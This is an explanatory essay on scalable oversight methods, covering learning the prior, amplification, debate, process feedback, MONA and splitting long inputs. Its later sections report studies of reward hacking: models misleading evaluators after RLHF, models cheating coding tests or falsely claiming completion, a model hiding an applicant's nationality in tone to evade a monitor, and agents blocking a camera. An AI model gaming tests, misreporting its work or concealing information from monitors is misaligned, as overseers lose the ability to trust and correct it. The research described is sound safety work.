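# Recursive task decomposition for extending human-imitating predictors to large inputs

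## What is being extended, and why a human cannot simply read everything

Recursive task decomposition is a way of training machine-learning models on questions whose background material is too long for a person to read. People judge small pieces of the material, and a model learns to reproduce their judgements. Copies of that model then handle the pieces of a larger problem, so that a person or another copy can judge the whole from their answers. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise systems whose work is hard for their supervisors to check. It can extend a human-imitating predictor, a model that outputs what a human would judge, given a question and some background material. Such a predictor learns from human examples, and humans can only give examples about material they have taken in.

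Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, met this limit in 2020 while working out a proposal that he called "learning the prior".

### A forecaster who cannot read the data

Suppose D is a dataset of questions x with observed answers y, and D* is a set of questions that have no answers yet. In Christiano's example, D holds forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The default method fits a neural network to D and runs it on D*. Many functions fit D about equally well, and which one training produces depends on incidental features of the method, such as a tendency towards small weights or towards whatever the optimiser reaches most easily. These tendencies act as a prior, favouring some explanations over others before any data arrive. Christiano objects that this prior has little to do with what a sensible person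 would believe after studying D. The mismatch does limited harm while new questions resemble old ones, but questions about the next few years may differ from past ones in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

Christiano builds up to his scheme through two easier cases. In the first, D and D* are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, so there is no need for machine learning because a person can read D, draw the lessons and work through D*. In the second, D* is large, but a person can still read D, or each new question depends on only a small part of it. Nobody can answer every question in D*, but people can forecast a random sample of them, and a model f can learn to predict those forecasts and supply the rest. People then make the step from past to future, and the network only has to generalize between questions from a single pool. Statisticians call this setting IID (independent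 and identically distributed), and networks are fairly dependable in it on average. Christiano accepts, though, that a random sample gives little protection against failures too rare to show up in it.

In the hard case, D contains perhaps billions of examples and the human has time to read only a few pages. Christiano proposes putting a text between the human and the data. This text, the latent Z, consists of background claims, models and estimates that the human takes as given when predicting. For forecasting, Z might include a few rules for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about how the world works and estimates of important quantities.

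A human can do two things with a Z of a few pages. They can accept it for the sake of argument and, for one question x, state how probable each answer y is. The notation for this is P(y|x,Z), the probability of y given x and Z. They can also judge, before looking at any data, how plausible Z is as a whole, which gives Prior(Z). The predictor f(y|x,Z) learns to match P(y|x,Z), and the scheme searches for the latent Z* with the highest value of

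$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y\mid x,Z)$$

The first term favours background material that a human finds believable on its face. The sum adds up, over every question in D, the logarithm of the probability that f, standing in for a human who relies on Z, gives to the answer that came true. A log-probability is zero for certainty and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so each recorded answer that Z makes surprising lowers Z's score.

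*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of the idea, shows that the formula is Bayes' rule. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) times the probability that Z gives to all the answers in D together. If the data points are independent given Z, that joint probability is a product with one factor per question, and taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above. The independence assumption lets a human supply P(y|x,Z) by looking at one question at a time, so nobody has to read all of D.

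An invented comparison shows how the terms trade off. Suppose that a human finds latent A a hundred times as plausible as latent B, but that a forecaster relying on A gives each true answer a probability of 0.6, while one relying on B gives it 0.7. A starts ahead by log 100, about 4.6 in natural logarithms. Each question gives back log(0.7/0.6), about 0.15, and B overtakes at the thirtieth question. Against billions of questions a head start of that size is nothing, so Prior(Z) matters mainly between latents that fit D about equally well and part ways on D*. (The gap need not stay small, though. A long Z makes many claims, and each uncertain claim can lower the plausibility of the whole.)

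It is not entirely clear what kind of object Z* is. Christiano wants Z to express uncertainty, for example by treating all values between 2 and 3 as equally likely for a disease's reproduction number. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports difficulty getting anything from the concrete versions of the scheme except a single best guess, the Z with the highest probability given the data.

### Imitative generalisation in four steps

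Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, turned the idea into a training procedure. She gave it that name because the networks imitate, while humans decide how to generalise from one set of questions to the other. The procedure uses one model for the human's prior, one for human answers on D and one for human answers on the new questions, although in practice the three would share weights.

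1. Humans rate how plausible each candidate Z is, and how plausible y is as an answer to a question x from D if one assumes Z. The prior model and the model for D learn to predict these ratings.
2. A search looks for the Z* that maximises the objective above.
3. While the search runs, humans go on rating the kind of latent it has currently reached, and both models retrain on the new ratings. Otherwise the search could wander off to texts unlike any that the models had learned to score.
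4. Humans who have Z* in front of them rate "yes" and "no" as answers to questions from the new set, and the remaining model learns to predict those ratings. This last model is the product.

Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for these probabilities directly, so she has them compare two latents, or two answers, and fits the models to the comparisons. With exact human judgements in place of the models, the result would match a correct Bayesian update on all of D. No network has to generalise from D to a different kind of question. In her running example, where every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, the human prior is what counts against a Z that identifies huskies by white pixels.

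Her version leaves out amplification to keep the explanation simple, so it applies to a Z that a human can read. She describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In a podcast interview that *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, she said she had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only a direction that seemed right.

### Why a few pages are not enough

This scheme produces the forecasts of a human with good notes. Christiano points out that this is "human-level" in a fairly restrictive sense, since a person who had spent years practising on D would do better than a newcomer with a few pages of its lessons. The scheme's real competitor is the network fitted directly to D, which is stronger than that practised person and can store regularities from billions of examples in its weights. Christiano wants forecasts at least as good as that network's on familiar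 kinds of question, because a safer method that predicts noticeably worse will lose out to the method it was meant to replace.

Stored knowledge of this sort arguably accounts for most of the gap between people and strong AI systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) starts from the thesis that a standard computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that are intractable in general. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the world. Humans would then lack learned facts more than computing power, and Z is supposed to hold those facts.

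So Z has to grow. Christiano imagines a library of books on important facts and rules of thumb. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests picturing Z as Wikipedia, which a person may consult for a few hours before answering each question, while a model learns to imitate the answers. Christiano also considers a text trillions of words long. Reading just one trillion words at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 7,600 years.

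When Z is that large, a human can neither predict answers from it nor estimate Prior(Z) directly. Prediction looks more manageable, because a particular question may depend on only a few passages of Z. Prior(Z) depends on every passage at once, so *Notes on Learning the Prior* expects estimating it to be the bigger obstacle. The search for Z* also gets harder, because long text gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having humans propose candidate latents and training a model to imitate how they explore. They hope this will make the search work, but neither offers an experiment to support it.

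### Amplification and debate

For a Z that nobody can read, Christiano proposes replacing the lone human judge with a human who has help. One form of help is amplification, in which a human, or a model of one, uses several copies of the current predictor to answer a question too large for a single copy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) lets the predictor improve.

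In rough outline, amplification would split a long latent into chunks and give each chunk to a copy of f that has learned from short latents. Suppose the question is whether a country's wheat exports will rise next year. One copy answers a question about rainfall from the chapters on climate, another answers a question about tariffs from the chapters on trade, and the human forecasts exports from their answers without reading either set of chapters. The human still defines what counts as a good answer throughout. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) makes the same point about amplification in general, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones and uses no external reward function. The paper's experiments showed that amplification could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but only in algorithmic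 environments, which are very different from a library of claims about the world.

Debate helps the human in a different way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a protocol in which two agents take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. With a large latent Z, the debaters would argue about what to predict for x, assuming everything in Z is true, and the judge would see only the parts of Z that they cite. This is appealing because one short passage can be enough to refute a false claim about a huge text, provided that an opponent finds it.

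Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions can be verified quickly. If both debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE), a class believed to be much larger. They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it was given 6 pixels of each image, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it was given 4. This resembles a judge seeing small parts of a large Z, but the judge was a machine and only had to identify a digit.

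The complexity result assumes that the judge is right and that the debaters have already found their best arguments. Lechner and colleagues instead treat debate as a learning problem, in which the debaters must learn how the judge decides from verdicts alone. They construct cases where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases and do not show how often real debates would behave this way, but they are a reason to doubt that a judge who is right 99% of the time will train a predictor that is right about as often.

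### Two reasons to split an input

A long document may not fit in a language model's input, and, as a separate problem, a human may be unable to judge the model's output. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced both limits when they trained models to summarise novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their models took in 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words, or around 65 times as much text as the models could take in, assuming the usual three-quarters of a word per token. A person would also have had to read the whole book to write or grade a summary of it, which by their estimate would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

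Context windows have grown enormously since 2021, and a model that can take in a novel in one pass does not itself need the book split into parts. Human reading speed has not changed. If anything, longer windows make that limit more pressing, because a model can now give an answer that depends on everything in a very long input, and a person who wants to check that answer unaided has to read the input too.

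Length is only part of what makes an answer hard to judge. Wu and colleagues distinguish tasks that take a human too much time from tasks that need specialised knowledge. Splitting a task addresses time fairly directly, but it helps with knowledge only if the pieces require less of it than the whole, and some questions stay difficult however finely they are divided. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of assessing whether a new AI system is safe. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment is to that system, and experts may well disagree about that too. They conclude that decomposition is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for the kind of research they discuss.

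### Answers that humans cannot check

*Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out Christiano's objection to the shortcut of letting a model read everything and rewarding it whenever a human approves of its answer. On questions humans cannot check, the model may do equally well by answering accurately or by working out which answer would look best to the people training it. The second policy may even be simpler to learn, since it involves only things the overseers can verify. For instance, a model that predicts what someone will say next probably represents something of what she is thinking, but people can grade its account of her thoughts only by how convincing it sounds.

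Researchers can measure the effect on questions where they know the answer and their evaluators do not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. After training, evaluators approved of more outputs, but the outputs were not reliably more correct. Evaluators' error rate on question answering rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Bowkis and colleagues expect more of this as models improve, because training against human reviewers shifts the remaining errors towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite cruder failures in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the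 time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many errors of this sort are still relatively easy to spot.

Learning the prior tries to avoid the problem by moving what a model would have learned from D into Z, where a human, with or without help, can use it and judge how believable it is. This changes what training rewards, but it doesn't necessarily control what the network learns. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a model could still learn some other goal and give human-like answers only while they serve that goal, and finds no strong argument that the scheme rules this out.

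## Choosing the training signal: human judgement or ground truth

Learning the prior has two unknowns, the predictor f and the latent Z. Christiano uses the recorded answers in D only to compare candidates for Z during the search, although they could in principle guide both. In an online exchange with Charlie Steiner about what it means to amplify f, he explained that f either imitates a human or learns through amplification or debate, and that in every case the human defines the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Training therefore never rewards f for being right about the data.

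"Amplifying f" therefore means extending human predictions to a larger Z, not making f more accurate. Suppose Z grows from three pages to a library, and the library contains a wrong figure for how strongly rainfall affects wheat yields. A well-amplified f should give the forecast that a human would reach by using the library competently, including any error the wrong figure causes. The search over Z should correct the figure, since it scores a corrected library higher if the correction makes the recorded answers more probable.

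Christiano compares the amplified human to a programming language and Z to a program written in it, with f as a fast approximation of running the program. In this comparison, the rule matters because a reader can tell what a program computes from its text only as long as nobody alters the interpreter to produce the expected output.

### Three descriptions of a husky

Barnes's huskies, all on snow in D but sometimes on grass in D*, show what goes wrong when f learns from the labels. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that D contains 100 husky photographs and that the search is comparing three latents:

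- $Z_1$ describes a husky as a wolf-like dog.
- $Z_2$ tells the labeller to answer "husky" when the lower half of the picture is mostly white.
- $Z_3$ describes a husky as a small, smooth-coated dog.

Labellers who have never heard of huskies find $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ equally believable and give each a log prior of −5. They find $Z_2$ a strange way to define a breed and give it −20. A human who assumes $Z_1$ or $Z_2$ is true gives the label "husky" a probability of 0.9 for each photograph, and one who assumes $Z_3$ is true gives it 0.1. If f imitates these humans, it adds 100 × ln 0.9, about −10.5, to the first two totals and 100 × ln 0.1, about −230, to the third.

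| Latent | Log prior | Imitating f: probability of "husky" | Total | Fitted f: probability of "husky" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$, wolf-like dog | −5 | 0.9 | −15.5 | 0.99 | −6 |
| $Z_2$, white pixels below | −20 | 0.9 | −30.5 | 0.99 | −21 |
| $Z_3$, small smooth-coated dog | −5 | 0.1 | −235 | 0.99 | −6 |

With the imitating f, $Z_1$ wins, and its two rivals lose for different reasons. The photographs count heavily against $Z_3$. They cannot count against $Z_2$, however many more snowy huskies D contains, so the whole gap of 15 between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ comes from the human prior. (Huskies on grass in D would help. If a human relying on $Z_2$ gave each of them 0.1, seven would be enough to outweigh that gap.)

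Suppose instead that f learns from the labels and gives "husky" a probability of 0.99 for all of these photographs, whichever latent comes with them. $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ then tie at −6, because the data no longer count against $Z_3$. The prior still counts against $Z_2$, but this makes little difference if f ignores the latent. f could be detecting snow even though $Z_1$ is the stated explanation, and its output for a husky on grass will depend on whatever pattern it learned from D. Barnes's version, in which humans label the new photographs using the winning latent, would fail differently, because the tie could result in them using $Z_3$ and labelling real huskies as not huskies.

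The fitted f also gets a higher total, −6 against −15.5. A developer who watched only the objective would conclude that training had improved.

Smaller departures from the rule do less damage. If f mostly imitates but has learned enough from the labels to give 0.85 under $Z_3$, where a human would give 0.1, the data favour $Z_1$ by 5.7 instead of about 220. That is still enough to choose the right description here, but a moderate prior preference for the wrong one would now reverse the result.

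### Could f absorb the facts anyway?

Steiner doubted that f and Z would stay separate, especially if training adjusted both at once. Background knowledge improves predictions, and f would normally have many more parameters than Z to store it in. He also suggested that a large Z might contain patterns that affect f as training data would but look little like human writing. Checking that Z resembles ordinary text would limit this somewhat, but he saw no comparable check for f. If training penalised f for predicting too well with a random Z, f could learn to recognise a random Z and predict badly with it. Steiner suspected an underlying philosophical problem, because there is no clear line between understanding language and modelling the world.

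Christiano replied that knowing facts about the data does not reduce f's loss, because f's target is the human's P(y|x,Z). A fact helps only if it is added to Z, where it can change the human's prediction. In the husky example, the human gives "husky" a probability of 0.1 under $Z_3$. If f has learned what huskies look like and answers 0.99, its average loss against the human's judgement is about 4.1, compared with about 0.3 for a faithful imitator.

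This seems right for the loss function, and it also makes the lack of a boundary between language and world knowledge less of a concern. To imitate the labellers, f has to encode what "wolf-like" means and much else that they know about dogs. This is acceptable as long as f uses that knowledge as they would.

The reply depends on the training code following the rule, which it might not do. The objective contains log f, so a routine that adjusted every parameter to raise the objective would fit f to the labels. The code has to hold f fixed while D scores the latents, and update f only on human judgements. For efficiency, Christiano expects to need one network that both acts as f and writes Z. That would make the rule harder to follow, because an update meant to improve Z would also change f. Human judgements would correct f, but only on the kinds of input that people judge.

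A second difficulty is that a pretrained network has already learned about huskies, so it will learn to follow a false description of them only if the human judgements include cases where people accepted false descriptions without question. The third is that the search favours any latent for which f errs towards the recorded answers, including text that would mean nothing to a person. The main defence against this is Barnes's rule that people keep rating the latents the search has currently reached.

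Even a faithful f inherits weaknesses of existing classifiers. Christiano said he expected his method to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. He regards existing image classifiers as distillations of human judgement already.

### What imitation gives up

On new photographs from the same snowy pool, the fitted f would still assign the right label a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.9 for the imitating f. This loss is a deliberate tradeoff in the rule, and the imitating f can recover it only through a better Z.

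For some knowledge there may be no better Z. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes points out that explaining in words how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and that people who look for describable features may not do as well as those who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. She imagines a blind labeller working from text alone. The text would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel, computing edges and other low-level features, so it would be extremely long. Diagrams can help sighted people recognise dogs, but it is much less clear what would help anyone with protein folding. Amplification lets a human use a longer Z, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody knows how to write down.

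Barnes's alternative is to let Z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A labeller can then run the parts for pointy ears and fluffy coats without understanding how they work. This recovers some of the lost accuracy but also brings back the husky problem. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the training photographs just as well as the correct note. The human prior has to count against the wrong note, for instance because the supposed husky detector fires without any input from the parts that detect ears, tails or coats. Christiano later wrote that a Z that could compete with ordinary training would probably have to look a lot like neural network weights, and he was unsure what a version that humans could reason with would look like.

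Where correct answers are plentiful and new questions resemble old ones, it isn't worth giving up the accuracy of ground truth to use human judgement. Many other systems that split long inputs rely on ground truth, including recursive language models, which their developers score on correct answers.

### Feedback on the process and on the outcome

Developers face a similar choice when they train models to reason in steps. Outcome-based feedback scores the final result, while process-based feedback scores each step, usually by whether a person considers it sound. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Newer systems perform far better, so the error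 rates are out of date, but the way final-answer errors and reasoning errors diverged is still instructive.

The process-based baseline learned to imitate solutions written by people. The outcome-based one generated many solutions and trained on those that reached the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model to score solutions, one on whether the final answer was correct and the other on human labels for individual steps. In the table, trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

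| Training | How the system picked among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own solutions with correct answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Trained on own solutions with correct answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
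| Imitating human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer error rates were similar, and the outcome-based baseline needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human labelling per problem, against hundreds for a full solution. But it made more mistakes in reasoning that led to correct answers. One of its solutions, to a problem about face masks, stated that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. Its trace error rate of 19.8% ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step, and the 11.4% it is compared with ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%.

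The outcome reward model complicates the contrast because it agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training the outcome-based system against this reward model instead of the final answers reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

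They warn against expecting the same elsewhere. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards good steps indirectly. An assistant that people score on satisfaction might do well by manipulating its users. Feedback on each action separately would remove the reward for influencing them, though it would not stop the assistant from doing so. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise. Process feedback, however, requires the people giving it to understand the work. A developer can optimise a computer chip by outcome using only measurements such as its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge of chip layout.

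*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) substantially increased misaligned behaviour when the reward was the change in the listener's beliefs. Such a reward reinforces whatever strategy shifts beliefs most, whether honest or dishonest. In this setting, the model's conduct and effectiveness both improved with a combination of explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how it persuaded.

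### MONA: approval instead of consequences

Even when each step is scored individually, if rewards for later results still shape the earlier steps, the model learns steps that look good and also set up a high score later, possibly by means its overseers would reject. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the model needed at least two of the steps together to obtain the reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the method they developed at Google DeepMind.

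Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected after it. MONA trains the model to choose the action a that, in state s, maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training does not credit an action with rewards from later steps. It can therefore encourage long-term planning only through $r^A$, so that planning must make sense to the overseer.

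Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model turned a programming problem into test cases, which a language model rated for correctness and validity, and then wrote code that those tests scored. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, and its performance on held-out tests was poor. The MONA model earned less measured reward and did better on the held-out tests.
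- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. By construction, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a score that should be impossible without knowing it, because the model learned to describe identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
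- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. Fully short-sighted agents did not.

In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality from the start, so the penalty had little to do with the concealment.

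MONA sits between imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning. If $r^A$ equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after the action, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. They describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitation gives none. MONA has a drawback similar to that of a readable Z, since an overseer may reject a good action whose value they can't see. Top players thought AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol was a blunder before it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who shared their view would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose misbehaviour they consider limited and still mostly detectable. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step, such as flattering a user.

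On a podcast, the host Daniel Filan questioned the test-writing result with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would give MONA no reason to avoid them. Lindner answered that the language model used as the rater probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, and that this was likely the main reason trivial ones did not win. The developers never ran the experiment with correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds a trivial set odd. Still, if he is right, MONA's success here depended partly on the rater rewarding thoroughness beyond what its instructions specified.

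Filan also raised Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that an overseer who approves an action has to predict where it will lead, and can be wrong. For example, they might approve the opening paragraph of a book because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. Short-sighted training would then reward the first step of a bad plan. Lindner's general defence is that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that the strange plans a model finds by default usually won't look that good.

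### When approval depends on results

The overseer's judgement also has to stay independent of actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested a seemingly sensible shortcut in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the decision, then used its score as the approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned, because the model being trained learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy picked it up.

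The MONA paper describes a range of ways to produce approval. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The paper suggests that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action is, assuming that the AI carries on from there. At the other end, the overseer waits until the whole episode is over and rewards the result, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

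Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from a learned judge. He first confirmed from the released results that the original hacking rate was 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA with exact approval. In his own runs, one classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated the same for hacking, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

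The frozen-reader result is directly relevant to learning the prior, because the search for Z* also optimises a text by how well a fixed reader, f, predicts real outcomes from it. If human readers respond to tone, a faithful f will too, and a Z could contain information that raises its score but that none of its claims state. Nobody could then judge whether that information was plausible, or whether it would still hold for the questions in D*. The analogy is inexact, since the frozen reader was a language model that had not been trained to imitate people. Prior(Z) should also penalise a text that people find odd, although the loan summaries did not look especially odd.

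A method that stores what it learns as instructions gives more encouraging evidence. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll leave a model's weights alone and use a second model to revise its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives, keeping revisions that raise its reward. This is close to searching for Z with f held fixed. In environments with exploitable rewards, the resulting prompts described the exploits in highly interpretable language, and people could delete those passages. The loan summaries may have turned out differently partly because reward changed the weights of the model writing them, which let it develop habits that no instruction mentioned. But the prompt method still relies on someone reading the prompt afterwards, because it scores prompts on reward alone and has no counterpart to Prior(Z).

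## Splitting the input and combining the answers

Training f only on human judgements determines what it should output, but not how to produce that output when the input is too long for one person, or one copy of f, to read. Someone has to choose where to cut the input, what to ask about each piece and how to combine the answers. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from ordinary language models answering questions with known answers. This evidence is fairly good for detecting when information is lost between the pieces and the final answer, but much less informative about whether a human would accept the way the input was split.

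### Four schemes

The simplest scheme cuts the input into chunks of a fixed length, gives each chunk to a separate copy of the model as a leaf task, and merges the answers in groups until one remains. Wu and colleagues' book summaries came from a tree of this general kind. If each composition task merges ten answers, a thousand chunks need 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 merges, and no leaf is more than three merges from the top. All the leaf tasks can run at once. However, each copy sees only its own chunk, so the copy given chapter 9 may be unable to identify who "she" refers to.

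A model can instead read the chunks in order and keep a running summary, which it rewrites after each one. That makes it easier to tell who "she" is. But the summary has limited room, and the model has to decide which details of chapter 2 to drop before it reads chapter 9, where some of them may turn out to matter. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) raise this objection to compaction in *Recursive Language Models*. Compaction is the common practice of summarising a long task history whenever it gets close to filling the model's context window.

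In retrieval, a search step scores passages by how well they match the question, and the model reads only the best matches. This works well for answering a question about wheat tariffs from a large library, because the computation required depends mainly on how much text the model fetches. It fails when the answer depends on nearly every passage, or when the passage that matters shares no obvious words with the question.

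Finally, a model can inspect the input and write its own plan, which may combine all of these methods. For example, the model might search for a name, split the matching chapters by scene and keep running notes on each character.

### What a chunk has to pass upward

How well each of these methods works depends on the question. Suppose a memoir is split into ten chunks. A separate copy of the model reads each chunk, and a final copy sees only the outputs of those ten copies.

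If the question is how often a name occurs in the memoir, each copy passes up one number and the final copy adds them. If the question is how many different people the memoir names, each copy has to pass up its list of names so that the final copy can remove duplicates, because chunks 2 and 7 may both include Anna Weber. A few words about each person would help too, since "Anna", "Dr Weber" and "my sister" could be the same woman.

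Finding the latest date requires even less information from each copy, which passes up only the latest date in its chunk. The final copy then takes the latest of the ten. This works for a memoir of any length, but a small change to the question can change what each copy has to return. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. Each copy has to return its two smallest numbers, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same chunk. Relative dates add another complication, because a copy has to pass up a phrase like "the spring after the wedding" unchanged if the wedding is in another chunk.

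Suppose the task is to find pairs of contradictory claims in different chunks. Chunk 3 might contain "I have never been to Lisbon", while chunk 8 describes the narrator's hotel there. A copy that reads only one chunk can't tell which of its claims another chunk contradicts, so it has to pass up every claim that might matter, which could be most of the text. With 40 claims per chunk, there are 72,000 pairs of claims from different chunks to compare. Sorting the claims by subject and comparing only within a subject takes much less computation, but it misses contradictions that cross subjects. Copies can instead read two chunks at a time, which takes 45 leaf tasks rather than ten but doesn't require selecting claims. This would still miss three claims in three different chunks that conflict only when taken together, such as that he left at noon, that the journey takes three hours and that he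 arrived at one.

Judging whether the narrator is reliable is harder still, because it is difficult to say in advance what each copy should report. Ten copies may each say that he seems candid, while the memoir as a whole shows that he is lying. The evidence may be an omission, or small differences between his accounts of the same evening. A tree in which answers only travel upward will probably lose this evidence. It helps if the final copy can send questions back down. If the ten short reports raise doubts about that evening, it might ask every copy what the narrator claims to have been doing. Each copy therefore first reports how he comes across, with supporting passages, and then answers the final copy's questions. Amplification allows this exchange, but the first reports must still contain enough to prompt the right questions.

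### Three places to lose information

Xu and colleagues give a way of separating these losses. Let S be the score of an answer, and y\* the correct answer to the whole input. Let a\* be the best set of messages that the chunks could pass up in the permitted format, and â the messages that the models do pass up. The model that combines them is h, and h\* is the best possible combiner. Then

$$\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)}=\frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)}\times\frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))}\times\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}$$

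The intermediate terms cancel, so this holds by definition. Its use is that each factor on the right isolates one fault:

- **Task noise** is what the pipeline loses even with perfect models, because the messages cannot carry what the question needs.
- **Aggregator noise** is what it loses when the combiner handles perfect messages badly.
- **Model noise** comes from mistakes in reading the chunks.

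If the factors were 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9, the pipeline would keep about 51% of the ideal score, and better models could raise that only to 60%. The first factor is close to 1 for the date question, but it could be very low for the narrator question if the format allows only a one-line verdict from each chunk.

Models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows, so this model noise can be a reason to split a text even when it fits in one context window. Xu and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, by splitting inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunk size made little difference for looking up a value in a list of pairs. Splitting beat a single pass for finding the k-th largest or smallest number, answering questions and summarising. Splitting did badly at inferring characters from dialogue, where the combiner would have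 needed nearly the whole input again. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens gave mixed, mostly marginal benefits, so cutting scenes at awkward places was probably not the main problem.

Accuracy was also higher when a planning model worked out what the copies should return than when each copy solved the question for its own chunk. In the second-smallest-number example, the planning model would ask each copy for the two smallest numbers in its chunk, while a copy solving the question itself would return only the second-smallest.

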